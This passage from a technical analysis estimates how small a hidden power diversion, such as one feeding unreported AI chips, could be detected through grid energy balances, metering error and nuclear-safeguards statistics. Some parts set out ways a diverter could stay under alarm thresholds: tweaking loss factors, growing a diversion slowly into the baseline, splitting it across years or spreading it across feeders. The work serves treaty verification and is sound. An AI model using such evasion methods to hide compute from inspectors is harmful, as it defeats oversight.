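Suppose that N customers use equal amounts of energy. Each meter has a random error of its own, with relative standard error e, and all of them have a further error in common, with relative standard error b. Adding the readings makes the random errors partly cancel, so that their effect on the total shrinks to e/√N. The common error raises or lowers every reading by the same percentage, so the total is off by that percentage too. Since the two parts are independent, their squares add:

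relative error of the total = √(e²/N + b²).

With 10,000 meters, a random error of e = 0.5% per meter and a shared bias of b = 0.1%, the random part of the error in the total is 0.5%/√10,000 = 0.005%. The total still has an error of about 0.1% because the shared bias does not average out.

| Number of meters | Random part | Shared part | Error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.51% |
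| 25 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.10% |

The random and shared parts of the error are equal when N = (e/b)², here 25 meters, and adding meters beyond about a hundred barely reduces the percentage error of the total. If each of the 10,000 customers draws 100 kW, the total is 1,000 MW. With random error alone, the smallest detectable diversion would be 0.16 MW, enough to power about 130 H100s. The shared error of 0.1%, a fifth of a single meter's random error, raises that to 3.3 MW, enough for 2,500 H100s.

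Even the random part of the error is larger when customers differ in size. If one site uses half of all the energy, its meter alone contributes e/2 to the error of the total, however many small meters measure the rest.

A gigawatt campus fed by five 200 MW circuits has too few meters for their errors to average out much. With a standard error of 0.23% per circuit, sigma for the total supply is 1.0 MW if the five errors are independent and 2.3 MW if they are fully correlated. Both are less than half of the 5 MW, or 0.5%, assumed for the whole balance. Good metering can therefore achieve 0.5%, provided that [the losses between the meters](#) are known almost as well.

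### Where shared error comes from

Calibration is one source of error that meters share. A utility's workshop compares its meters with a reference instrument, which a laboratory has compared with a more accurate one, and so on up to a national standard. An error in the workshop's instrument passes to every meter adjusted with it. Meters of the same design may also respond in the same way to heat or distorted current, and a rounding fault in one firmware version would affect every meter that runs it. Components of the same age may drift in the same direction, and all the outdoor meters in a district are exposed to the same weather.

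Even a duplicate meter on the same circuit can share the main meter's error. Elexon's code requires two meters and two sets of current transformers for each large circuit, but it allows a single voltage transformer with two output windings. The two meters can then agree closely even when both receive the wrong voltage. The code mentions a blown fuse as a fault that could affect both meters and requires an alarm for it.

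The effect of a shared error depends on which meters share it. An energy balance subtracts one set of readings from another, so if the supply meter and all the customers' meters read 0.1% high, the errors almost cancel. A laboratory mistake that affects all the meters equally therefore does little harm. A design fault in the customers' meters remains in the difference, because the supply meter is usually a different model. Meter error also does not cancel in Scher and Thiergart's power accounting, which compares a site's meter reading with the calculated draw of its chips.

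### What recalibration can remove

Testing a sample of installed meters can measure the error they share. If a laboratory tests 400 meters with a random error of 0.5%, it can determine their average error to within 0.5%/20 = 0.025%, plus the error of the test equipment. With test equipment accurate to 0.05%, correcting all 10,000 meters by that average would reduce the shared error from 0.1% to about 0.056%, and the detectable diversion from 3.3 to 1.8 MW. Testing all 10,000 meters would only reduce the shared error to about 0.05%, because the error of the test equipment would remain.

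For this purpose inspectors would need the size and sign of each error. A report that 99% of meters were within their limits would not show whether most of them read slightly high. Suitable field programmes exist. The Association of Meter Operators' *Code of Practice 4 (CoP4)* describes one in which Elexon was due to start a round of sample calibrations of older British meters in February 2026, to see how accuracy degrades towards the end of a meter's working life. Elexon tells the companies that operate the meters what is required and which meters are in scope, and they must send it an annual report. The programme covers connections smaller than those in the error budget above. The 0.1% used here for shared error is an illustration, and results from such samples could replace it with a measured value.

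A laboratory test at 23 °C with a clean waveform also does not capture any error the meter develops in a hot cabinet with distorted current, and the meter starts to drift again once it is back in service. Instrument transformers are harder to retest because they are part of the high-voltage circuit, which engineers generally have to disconnect first. IEC/IEEE's *Instrument transformers* (2025) sets out how to evaluate the uncertainty of their accuracy tests, including tests on site. The transformers account for most of the error in the 200 MW budget, so an inspectorate that recalibrated only the meters would leave most of it in place.

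## Grid losses and the energy that electricity markets cannot account for

Even with accurate meters at both ends of a power line, the accountant must estimate how much energy the line turns into heat. Engineers call this technical loss, and any error in the estimate ends up in the unaccounted-for energy.

### Why the loss percentage changes with load

A wire with resistance R that carries a current I turns I²R watts into heat, so twice the current means four times the loss. Transformers also lose energy in their iron cores. The grid voltage magnetises the iron in alternating directions 50 or 60 times a second, which heats it. This core loss stays nearly constant for as long as the transformer is switched on, whether or not any customer draws power.

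In the industrial district from the earlier example, engineers estimate the loss at 3% of an average load of 100 MW. Suppose that 1 MW of this loss is core loss and 2 MW is resistive, and that current rises in proportion to load.

| Load | Core loss | Resistive loss | Total loss | Share of load | Error of a flat 3% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW | 1.1 MW | 4.5% | 0.4 MW too low |
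| 50 MW | 1 MW | 0.5 MW | 1.5 MW | 3.0% | none |
| 100 MW | 1 MW | 2.0 MW | 3.0 MW | 3.0% | none |
| 150 MW | 1 MW | 4.5 MW | 5.5 MW | 3.7% | 1.0 MW too low |
| 200 MW | 1 MW | 8.0 MW | 9.0 MW | 4.5% | 3.0 MW too low |

At a peak of 200 MW, an accountant who still assumed losses of 3% would find another 3 MW missing, enough to run 2,300 H100s, even if nobody had diverted any power.

The flat percentage also gives the wrong loss over a whole day. If the district spends twelve hours at 50 MW and twelve at 150 MW, its average load is still 100 MW, but its resistive loss averages 2.5 MW instead of 2 MW because the loss rises with the square of the current. The estimate is then 12 MWh a day too low, which would explain more than two-fifths of the 28 MWh that the district could not account for.

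Resistive losses depend on temperature and power factor as well as load. The resistance of copper and aluminium rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so wires that are 25 degrees hotter lose about 10% more at the same current. A fall in the power factor from 1 to 0.9 raises the current needed to deliver the same power by 11% and the resistive loss by 23%.

Grid losses vary widely between countries. The United States loses roughly 5% of its electricity in transmission and distribution. India loses well above 10%, though that figure includes theft as well as heat.

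### Why a large loss can be harmless

If engineers knew that a grid lost exactly 20% of its supply, they could subtract that loss without making the balance less precise. Only the uncertainty in the loss adds to sigma. As a share of supply, that uncertainty is the loss multiplied by the relative error of the estimate. For example, a loss of 6% with a relative standard error of 10% adds an uncertainty of 0.6% of supply.

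The table applies this to a grid with a supply of 1,000 MW. It assumes that all the supply meters share a metering error of 0.23%, the figure for a well-equipped large connection, and that this error is independent of the error in the loss. Errors in the customers' meters would add to the uncertainty.

| Loss | Relative error of the loss estimate | Sigma from the loss | Sigma of the balance | Detectable diversion |
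|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0% | 0 | 0.23% | 7.6 MW |
| 2% | 10% | 0.20% | 0.30% | 10 MW |
| 6% | 2% | 0.12% | 0.26% | 8.5 MW |
| 6% | 5% | 0.30% | 0.38% | 12 MW |
| 6% | 10% | 0.60% | 0.64% | 21 MW |
| 20% | 2% | 0.40% | 0.46% | 15 MW |

A diversion is easier to detect on the grid that loses 20% of its energy than on the one that loses 6%, if engineers know the first loss to within 2% and the second only to within 10%. On the second grid, uncertainty in the loss estimate accounts for 87% of sigma², so better meters would hardly help. The smallest diversion detectable there, 21 MW, would run about 16,000 H100s.

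A computing campus can account for its energy more accurately than a public grid because its cables are short. If it loses 2% of its power and its engineers know that loss to within a tenth of its value, sigma stays well below the 0.5% assumed for the one-gigawatt campus.

### How engineers estimate losses

Engineers calculate losses on high-voltage lines with a load-flow model. They enter the resistance of every line and transformer, the output of every power station and the demand at every substation, and a program works out the current in each line and adds up the I²R losses. The accuracy of the result depends on the inputs, including the wires' temperature and the pattern of generation.

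Local networks have too many wires and too few instruments for this to work everywhere, so a utility may instead measure losses on a sample of feeders, the lines that run out from a substation, and extrapolate. If the standard deviation of losses across feeders is 30% of the average loss, a random sample of 25 feeders estimates that average with a standard error of 6% of its value. On a network that loses 6% of its supply, that error is nearly 0.4% of the supply. If the utility samples its newest feeders because those have the instruments, it adds a bias that a larger sample of them will not remove.

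Markets turn the results into loss factors, which convert energy at the customer's meter into the energy that had to enter the grid. Australia's market operator, AEMO, multiplies the metered energy by the loss factor. In an example in its *Calculation and Allocation of Unaccounted for Energy (UFE)* (2022), 9 kilowatt-hours at a connection with a factor of 1.01 count as 9.09. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid and wholesale market for most of the state, first adds local losses according to the customer's voltage level. It then divides the total by one minus the transmission loss factor, as ERCOT's *Section 11* (2024) prescribes. With a transmission factor of 2.5%, this division turns 100 MWh into 102.6 MWh.

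ERCOT's difficulties with that transmission factor show how such an estimate can go wrong. Its planners used to model an on-peak and an off-peak case for each season, then use a straight-line formula to calculate the factor for every quarter-hour from the total load. A straight line is reasonable because resistive loss, as a percentage, rises in proportion to load, but it works only if power keeps flowing along the modelled routes. According to ERCOT's *PWG Meeting Notes* (2017), the seasonal factors depended on a single modelled interval. In one review, power stations around Houston were generating less than normal in that interval, so the city drew power from further away and the expected losses for the whole grid rose.

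ERCOT replaced the seasonal factors on 28 March 2025, as its *Implementation Details of NPRR1145* (2025) announced. It now gets losses from its state estimator, a program that fits a model of the grid to live measurements. For each interval, the method in ERCOT's *Section 13* (2023) divides the calculated line and transformer losses by the total load. This deals with the Houston problem, because the model follows the actual pattern of generation. The program still calculates losses from each line's resistance, so an error in the recorded resistances would still affect the result. The change also does not affect the loss factors for local networks, which ERCOT calculates for each interval from the system load, using a formula whose coefficients the utilities supply.

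### The residual as a counterpart of MUF

A residual always remains after a market operator subtracts consumption and estimated losses from generation, and somebody has to pay for it. Operators therefore calculate it routinely, and some publish it. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, counts imports over the direct-current links to neighbouring grids as generation and exports as load. This residual is electricity's closest equivalent to the material unaccounted for (MUF) at a nuclear plant, though ERCOT calculates it every 15 minutes instead of once a year. MUF compares records with a physical inventory, whereas ERCOT's residual depends on modelled losses and, for some customers, modelled load, because ERCOT uses a standard profile to spread the total over the month where a meter gives only a monthly reading.

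ERCOT treats its whole grid as one balance area and shares the residual among customers according to their consumption and a weight. The weight is 1 for profiled customers on local networks, 0.5 for customers there whose meters record every interval, and 0.1 for interval-metered customers connected directly to the transmission grid. Municipal and cooperative utilities that have stayed out of retail competition pay nothing for the residual if they have interval meters at transmission voltage. In 2016, ERCOT assigned 91% of the residual to interval-metered customers on local networks. The weights and each group's consumption determine that share, so it does not show where the energy went.

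Australia uses smaller balance areas. AEMO calculates a residual for each local area, which is in effect a single distribution network. AEMO's *UFE Focus Group Meeting 1 Pack with Notes* defines the residual as the energy that arrives from the transmission grid, minus what passes to neighbouring networks and what customers consumed, adjusted for local losses. Errors in the transmission loss therefore do not affect it. AEMO's *UFE Reporting Guidelines Consultation Final Report* also sets out benchmarks based on each area's own history, including the median, the average, and an upper and a lower limit for the weekly residual. An inspector could use the upper limit as an alarm threshold.

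The Australian accounts also take time to settle because AEMO recalculates the residual as corrected meter readings arrive. The final settlement files listed in AEMO's *Unaccounted for Energy (UFE) Information and Reports* appear about six weeks after a four-week period ends, and the files for later revisions appear about eight months after it ends. An inspector who acted on the first figures would sometimes be investigating a late meter reading rather than diverted power.

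Britain's electricity market removes the residual by adjusting some customers' recorded consumption. In each of 14 regions, it multiplies the consumption of these customers, traditionally those without half-hourly readings, by a group correction factor so that total consumption plus estimated losses equals the energy arriving from the transmission grid. If these customers use half of a region's energy, a factor of 1.02 corresponds to a residual of about 1% of the region's energy. A factor below 1 means that the residual was negative.

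### Fourteen years of residuals in Texas

ERCOT has published an annual analysis for most of the market's existence, and its 2017 presentation gives the figures for 2003 to 2016. The last column shows each total as a steady load.

| Year | Residual (MWh) | Share of load | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1,672,727 | 0.4% | 191 MW |
| 2004 | 1,344,289 | 0.4% | 153 MW |
| 2005 | 1,082,561 | 0.3% | 124 MW |
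| 2006 | 2,304,458 | 0.7% | 263 MW |
| 2007 | 2,914,297 | 0.9% | 333 MW |
| 2008 | 1,541,086 | 0.4% | 175 MW |
| 2009 | 1,351,187 | 0.4% | 154 MW |
| 2010 | 1,756,344 | 0.55% | 200 MW |
| 2011 | 1,453,256 | 0.43% | 166 MW |
| 2012 | 1,002,761 | 0.31% | 114 MW |
| 2013 | −395,393 | −0.12% | −45 MW |
| 2014 | 298,578 | 0.09% | 34 MW |
| 2015 | 240,091 | 0.07% | 27 MW |
| 2016 | 644,293 | 0.18% | 73 MW |

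The percentages before 2010 are coarse, and the one for 2003 can't be right because it would imply a larger load than in 2016. The later percentages are consistent with the energy totals.

These residuals are small next to a loss of several percent, and they shrank. Advanced meters probably helped, since they replace an estimated profile with a reading for each interval. By 2017 they served 96% of the 6.4 million residential accounts in ERCOT's yearly review of profiles. The daily residuals also shrank. ERCOT gives a yearly sum of the daily percentages, apparently using their absolute values. If so, the average size of the daily residual fell from 0.9% of load in 2010 to 0.26% in 2016.

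ERCOT attributes unaccounted-for energy to errors in measuring generation and unplanned flows over the links to other grids. It also lists missing or wrong customer readings, wrong customer profiles and theft, along with errors in the loss model, the loss calculation and the code that assigns a customer to a loss factor. It doesn't divide the total among these causes. Between 2015 and 2016, the total rose by 0.11% of load, and ERCOT's Randy Roberts named the transmission loss factors as the main driver. If they explained the whole rise, the estimate of losses, which are near 2.5% of load, shifted by 4 to 5% relative to the true value. This shift includes only the error that changed between the two years, and a constant error could be larger.

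The amount of missing energy can't physically be negative, so the negative figure for 2013 means that the accounts overstated consumption, losses or both. If a grid loses 2.0% of its load and the loss factor allows for 2.5%, the accounts subtract energy that was never lost, and the residual falls by 0.5% of load. When the forecast loss factors for 2017 were around 2.5%, the working group thought the residual might turn negative again.

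A negative residual can hide diverted power. Customers in the ERCOT region consumed more than 488 million MWh in 2025, an average of about 55,700 MW (ERCOT, 2026). If the accounts still carried the 2013 bias, someone could divert 67 MW, enough for about 51,000 H100s, and the residual would only rise to zero. A government that controlled the loss model could deliberately lower the residual by raising the loss factor. An increase from 2.5% to 2.6% would hide about 56 MW and look like routine maintenance of the model.

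Clerical mistakes can push the residual the other way. In September 2023, a data entry error led ERCOT to classify energy used by some ordinary customers as unaccounted for on statements covering parts of March, July, August and September. ERCOT (2023) announced the error in October and issued corrected statements.

### How large a new diversion would have to be

ERCOT's rules require the annual analysis to give the size of the residual, its cost, its share of load and any contributing factors. They do not require a standard error or set an alarm threshold. In an exchange published as *EMS TLFs vs. Seasonal TLFs* (Roberts and Nguyen, 2022), Andy Nguyen of the Lower Colorado River Authority, a Texas power and water agency, asked at what percentage of load ERCOT considered the residual significant. Roberts sent some correlation figures and referred the remaining questions to the market's working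 groups.

The published series allows a rough answer if we assume that the residual varies around a constant mean and that its yearly values are independent and normally distributed. We also assume that a new diversion runs at constant power throughout one year and is metered at the generators but not at any customer. The standard deviation of the past values can then serve as sigma. From 2010 to 2016, the mean was 0.22% of load and the standard deviation was 0.23%. For the last four of those years alone, the standard deviation was 0.13%.

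Multiplying sigma by 3.29, as is done for a nuclear plant, treats the mean and sigma as known exactly, although they are estimated from only a few values. The usual correction for short records allows for the error in the mean and replaces the normal curve with Student's t distribution, which has wider tails. The table shows the results of both methods at the 2025 load.

| Years used | Sigma | Detectable diversion, 3.29 rule | Detectable diversion, corrected for the short record |
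|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | 128 MW | 420 MW (320,000 H100s) | 510 MW (395,000 H100s) |
| 2013–2016 | 70 MW | 230 MW (180,000 H100s) | 350 MW (270,000 H100s) |

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s, drawing 130 MW, would trigger an alarm only about one time in four with the longer record, even without the correction. A single load of several hundred megawatts would need high-voltage lines, which the satellite images proposed by Scher and colleagues could show. The annual balance would be more useful for detecting many small diversions, or a utility that left some of its connections out of the records.

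The assumption that the old variation still applies is the most likely to have failed. The series shows a downward trend, which inflates sigma for the longer record, and the loss factors that drove much of the variation are no longer in use. ERCOT's *Minutes of the Wholesale Market Subcommittee (WMS) Meeting* (2025) record a presentation on how the residual had behaved since the factors changed. If the new factors halved sigma, the smallest detectable diversion would also halve, but it would still be well over 100 MW even on the more favourable of the two records. The annual reports since 2017, listed in ERCOT's *UFE Analysis Reports*, would give an inspector a longer record and so reduce the correction.

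Comparing each year with earlier ones has an advantage over a single balance because it removes any constant error in the losses or the meters, but it also removes any constant diversion. Any theft already under way in 2010 is part of the 0.22% mean, which amounts to 120 MW at the 2025 load. A diverter could also exploit the method by starting small and adding 50 MW a year. Each addition would move the residual by 0.09% of load, well within the normal variation, and an inspector who recalculated the mean each year from recent values would gradually include the diversion in the baseline.

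## Dividing the balance into shorter periods and smaller areas

The annual comparison of residuals in Texas can detect a diversion that starts in January only after the year has ended, and only if the diversion stands out against the errors of the whole grid. An inspector could instead close a balance every day, or a separate one for each substation. Shorter periods or smaller areas give earlier or more precise alarms, but whether they also reveal smaller diversions depends on how the diverter takes the power.

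### Abrupt and protracted diversion

Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, distinguishes abrupt diversion, where the whole amount is taken in one balance period, from protracted diversion, where a little is taken in each of many periods. The smallest training run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit needs about 365 MWh. Using that energy in one day requires a load of 15 MW, enough for nearly 12,000 H100s, while spreading it over a year requires only 42 kW, enough for 32. If the daily balance of a computing campus has a standard error of 1 MW, the one-day run amounts to 15 standard errors, and the one-year run to only 0.04 standard errors on any given day.

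Nuclear inspectors call frequent balancing near-real-time accountancy. Operators normally stop a reprocessing plant for its annual inventory, so more frequent balances require another way to measure the material inside. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) describes a version that measures the plutonium in the process tanks while the plant is running.

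### Page's test, step by step

The simplest way to use daily balances is to test each one separately, but each of the year's 365 tests could give a false alarm. If the errors are independent from day to day, the threshold must rise from 1.645 to 3.63 sigma to keep the chance of any false alarm in the year at 5%. On the campus with a sigma of 1 MW, a steady diversion of 1.5 MW would then trigger an alarm on only one day in 60.

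Sequential tests do better by carrying evidence forward from one balance to the next. In Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, the inspector keeps a running score S. Each day the inspector adds the day's balance x, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and resets the score to zero if the result is negative:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − k).

An alarm is raised when S exceeds a limit h. Without diversion, x averages zero, so the allowance tends to lower the score. A steady diversion larger than k makes the score climb. The reset prevents a run of low balances from building up a credit that would hide a later diversion.

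According to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, the best k is half the diversion the inspector wants to find. The inspector then chooses the limit, h, to give the desired false-alarm rate. For a diversion of 1 MW on the campus, k is 0.5 MW, and an h of 7 MW gives a false alarm in about 5% of years. In the table, someone starts diverting 1.5 MW on day 5. All figures are in megawatts.

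| Day | Diverted | Balance x | S yesterday + x − k | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 7.4 (alarm) |

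The alarm comes on the seventh day of the diversion, although no single balance reaches 3.63 MW. The average delay for a diversion of this size is about eight days, compared with two months for separate daily tests.

Page's test with these settings is less likely than the separate daily test to detect a short burst. A one-day diversion of 5 MW would trigger the daily test 91% of the time, but would usually leave the score in Page's test below 7. Burr and colleagues therefore suggest running two Page's tests side by side, one with a large k and small h for abrupt diversion and one with a small k and large h for protracted diversion.

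The test in this form requires independent balances, and successive balances at a plutonium plant are not independent. The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so overestimating it makes the first balance too low and the second too high. Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the part of each balance that they can predict from earlier ones. Constant measurement bias also complicates the test. *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2011) describes a plant simulation at Sandia National Laboratories that estimated the bias during a learning period and then removed it. This correction would also hide a diversion already under way during the learning period, as the Texas baseline would.

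A fixed accounting year also lets a diverter lower the probability of detection by taking half the material in one year and half in the next, as Burr and colleagues point out. An annual test that would detect the whole amount 95% of the time has only a 50% chance of detecting the half taken in each year. Page's test can continue past the year's end without resetting the score. Avenhaus objected to such open-ended tests on political grounds, because states without nuclear weapons want a verdict at fixed dates that nothing is missing.

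### What simulations of reprocessing plants found

An international workshop that began in 1980, with specialists from Japan, the United States, West Germany and the IAEA, compared such tests on simulated data. Its model plant handled 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel and 10,000 kg of plutonium a year. About 555 kg of plutonium was in the process at any time, roughly 95% of it in some 25 tanks. The participants assumed standard errors of 1% for the plant's input and the tank contents, and 0.3% for the product. They tried eleven test procedures under 26 sets of conditions, two of which included no diversion so that they could check the false-alarm rate.

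In one group of cases, someone took about 30 kg over five or ten balance periods. A single test of the total after 35 periods detected this 52% of the time, regardless of when the diversion took place, while the best sequential test detected it practically every time. Gupta also reports that the sequential test detected 30 kg taken over 10 to 30 days with a probability above 95%. For slower diversions, closing the balance less often worked better. When the diversion took between 40 and 200 days, the probability of detection was about 25% with daily balances and 78% with ten-day balances.

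The workshop's assumptions favoured detection. For the main comparison, it assumed that the unmeasured plutonium in pipes and other equipment, about 30 kg, stayed constant and that shared errors in the tank measurements cancelled. In the trials with slower diversions, the first 21 balances were free of diversion. Gupta therefore treats the results of the main comparison as the highest sensitivity to expect.

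Later simulations at the same German research centre covered plants handling 100 to 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and seven patterns of diversion, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985), in *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*, found that frequent balances could improve both the detectable amount and the detection time by a factor of 10 to 20 over annual balances, but only under certain operating conditions and for some of the diversion patterns.

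Cipiti and colleagues simulated the removal of 8 kg over 300 hours. Page's test raised an alarm after about 25 hours, when less than 1 kg had gone. However, to save computing time, they ran the test only in the part of the plant where they had programmed the diversion. Inspectors at a real plant would not know where to look, so they would have to run the test everywhere, with higher limits to keep the overall false-alarm rate down.

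Large plants remained difficult despite these successes. Frey, Bakel and colleagues (2011), in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, say that even the most optimistic near-real-time methods then in use had a low probability of detecting the loss of 8 kg at a plant like Rokkasho. They proposed monitoring the dissolving process itself, because leaving 8 kg undissolved over 90 working days would require easily visible changes in temperature, acid concentration or reaction time. Burr and colleagues consider near-real-time accountancy valuable but "not a panacea", since one annual test detects slow diversion slightly better.

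### One hundred feeders

Dividing the balance into smaller areas works much like dividing it into shorter periods. Suppose 100 feeders carry 10 MW each, and a check meter at the head of each one allows a separate balance. If the errors in these balances are independent, each with a sigma of 50 kW, they partly cancel in the total of 1,000 MW, whose sigma is 50 × √100 = 500 kW. A theft of 500 kW from one feeder is then 10 sigma in that feeder's balance but only 1 sigma in the total. If the thief instead takes 5 kW from every feeder, the theft is 0.1 sigma in each balance.

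If the 100 tests together are to have a false-alarm rate of 5%, each can have a rate of only about 0.05%. This raises the threshold for each test from 1.645 to 3.28 sigma, or 164 kW. The table compares the feeder tests with a single test of the total for the same 500 kW theft.

| Feeders tapped | Theft per feeder | In units of sigma | Chance of an alarm, 100 feeder tests | Chance of an alarm, one test of the total |
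|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 kW | 10 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 250 kW | 5 | 99.8% | 26% |
| 5 | 100 kW | 2 | 44% | 26% |
| 10 | 50 kW | 1 | 15% | 26% |
| 100 | 5 kW | 0.1 | 7% | 26% |

Despite the higher threshold, the feeder tests can detect a much smaller theft if it is all on one feeder. They can detect a diversion of about 250 kW, enough to power 190 H100s, compared with 1.6 MW for the test of the total. But a thief who taps seven or more feeders is more likely to escape the feeder tests than the test of the total.

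An inspector can check for both patterns of theft, with little loss of sensitivity, by running both kinds of test and giving each half of the false-alarm rate. The chance of detecting the evenly spread theft then falls from 26% to about 20%, while the detectable diversion on a single feeder hardly changes.

Feeder tests are also less vulnerable to shared error. If all 100 balances shared a further error of 0.1%, sigma for each feeder would rise only from 50 to 51 kW, but sigma for the total would more than double, to 1.1 MW.

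### The limit on what subdivision can achieve

No other way of combining the 100 balances would raise the 26% chance of detecting a thief who spreads the theft evenly. This follows from a theorem that Avenhaus and J. L. Jaech published in 1981. For a given amount diverted and a given overall false-alarm rate, no test can guarantee a higher detection probability against every possible pattern of diversion than a test of the single total balance.

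Avenhaus and Frick (1974), in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, had already analysed inspection over several periods as a game between inspector and diverter. The proof in Avenhaus takes the same approach, and it is simplest when the errors are independent. Let Dᵢ be the amount taken from feeder i and sigmaᵢ the standard error there. An inspector who knew the pattern would multiply each balance by Dᵢ/sigmaᵢ² and add up the results. No other test is better against that pattern, and its detection probability at a false-alarm rate of 5% is

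Φ(d − 1.645), where d² = the sum of Dᵢ²/sigmaᵢ² over all feeders.

The diverter minimizes d for a fixed total D by making each Dᵢ proportional to sigmaᵢ², so a feeder with twice the sigma supplies four times as much of D. All the weights are then equal, and the inspector's best test is the sum of the balances, which is the total balance. The total balance detects D with the same probability however the diverter divides it, so an inspector who uses it is sure of that probability. No test can guarantee a higher one, because none does better when each Dᵢ is proportional to sigmaᵢ².

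The theorem also covers correlated errors, and it applies to successive periods as well as to feeders. When an inspector adds successive balances, the inventories in between cancel, leaving only the opening inventory, the closing inventory and the transfers. This result is consistent with the workshop's finding that ten-day balances detect slow diversion better than daily ones.

The theorem assumes normally distributed errors whose sizes and correlations the inspector knows. It also assumes that the diverter chooses the pattern of diversion in advance and can divide the total freely, and that the inspector gives a verdict only at the end. These conditions often don't hold in practice, and subdivision is then more useful than the theorem suggests.

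Some diverters cannot spread their load across many feeders. Taking 500 kW evenly from 100 feeders means placing fewer than four H100s on each. Every site would be below the draft treaty's limit of 16 for unmonitored clusters, but the diverter would need a hundred sites and a way to make the chips work together. If the chips have to be in one building, they will put a conspicuous load on one feeder.

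The theorem also does not account for the benefits of detecting a diversion early or locating it. A warning in the second week of a training run may allow inspectors to stop it, while one at the end of the year would not. An alarm on one feeder narrows the search to 10 MW of customers, compared with 1,000 MW for an alarm on the total.

### Storage and clock errors in short electricity balances

The electricity stored on the campus is small compared with its annual use, but not compared with its hourly use. Suppose the campus has 200 MWh of batteries and engineers can determine the stored energy with a standard error of 2 MWh. A balance needs readings at the start and end, which together contribute a standard error of 2 × √2 = 2.8 MWh. In an hourly balance, that error is equivalent to 2.8 MW, so the smallest detectable diversion would be at least 9.3 MW even with perfect meters. In a daily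 balance, the same error is equivalent to only 0.12 MW.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in reprocessing plants. Inventory errors dominated at the smallest plants, and throughput errors dominated at the largest.

A dishonest operator could also overstate the energy in the batteries, but only up to their capacity. Claiming that empty batteries were full would hide 200 MWh once, equivalent to 8.3 MW for a day or 23 kW for a year.

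The balance also contains an error if the supply meter and the customers' meters do not start and end their intervals at the same moment. The error in energy equals the clock difference times the change in load over the interval. If the load rises from 600 to 1,000 MW and the clocks differ by 10 seconds, the error is 400 MW × 10 seconds, or 1.1 MWh. That would look like a diversion of 1.1 MW in an hourly balance and 4.4 MW in a 15-minute one. Over a full day, the load often returns to about where it started, so the error is close to zero.

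Subtracting instantaneous power readings is even riskier. If thousands of chips pause together and the load drops by 100 MW within a second, two readings taken a second apart can differ by 100 MW even though no power is missing. Meters that record energy over synchronised intervals avoid most of this problem. For a campus like this one, daily balances are short enough to give a warning within days and long enough to keep storage and clock errors small. Hourly balances would help mainly in detecting a large load that ran for only a few hours.

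## How utilities find stolen electricity, including power for cryptocurrency mining

The residual that Texas publishes includes theft but does not show how much of it is theft. Utilities that lose more to theft have a stronger reason to find out how much, and they send inspectors to look for it. In recent years, many of the loads those inspectors found were computers mining cryptocurrency, which perform trillions of calculations a second to earn digital coins. These raids are the closest thing to a field record of unauthorized computation detected through its power use.

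### A loss that nobody measures

Besides their technical loss, utilities have a non-technical loss, which is energy that reached customers but never appeared on a bill. Theft causes part of it, and faulty meters and wrong records cause the rest. Since no meter records it, a utility calculates it as a remainder:

non-technical loss = supply − billed energy − estimated technical loss.

Suppose a city utility takes in 1,000 MW on average, bills its customers for 920 MW and estimates its technical loss at 60 MW. The remaining 20 MW is its estimated non-technical loss. If the standard errors are 2.3 MW for the supply, 3 MW for the billed total (because of late readings and unmetered street lights) and 6 MW for the technical loss, the combined standard error is 7.1 MW. The 95% confidence interval for the non-technical loss is therefore 6 to 34 MW. The utility might report "2% theft" when the true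 loss could be below 1% or above 3% of supply, and broken meters could account for part of it.

A utility with a great deal of theft can estimate the total stolen with a smaller percentage error. If it supplies 1,000 MW, bills 700 MW and loses 100 MW as heat, give or take 10 MW, the remainder is 200 MW with a standard error of 11 MW. But a single new diversion is harder to detect there, because the existing theft also varies. If that theft typically shifts by 10% from year to year, it adds 20 MW to sigma, and the smallest new diversion that stands out is at least 66 MW, enough to power about 50,000 H100s.

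Real grids span at least this range. In Texas, the whole residual averaged 0.22% of load from 2010 to 2016, although an overestimate of technical losses may have hidden some theft. In recent years, the utility that serves Peshawar, in north-west Pakistan, has lost more than a third of its incoming electricity to heat and theft combined.

Indian utilities publish a broader figure, the aggregate technical and commercial loss, which also counts unpaid bills. A utility that bills 90% of its supply and collects 95% of what it bills gets paid for 85.5%, so its aggregate loss is 14.5% even if nobody steals anything. The state-owned distributor in Maharashtra, MSEDCL, aims to cut its aggregate loss below 10% within three years, according to The Hitavada's *MSEDCL detects over 28,000 power theft cases in 3 months* (2026). That target isn't comparable with a Texan residual, which excludes the heat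 losses and unpaid bills counted in the Indian figure.

### Check meters

To find out where the energy goes, a utility can install a check meter upstream of a group of customers, usually at a transformer or the head of a feeder, and compare its reading with the total from the customers' meters. Theft within the group is easier to see when the group is small, and the customers on one street transformer are about the smallest group a utility can use.

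This example uses a transformer that supplies 100 customers with 150 kW in total. The assumptions below are looser than those for the 200 MW connection because utilities buy cheaper equipment for a street.

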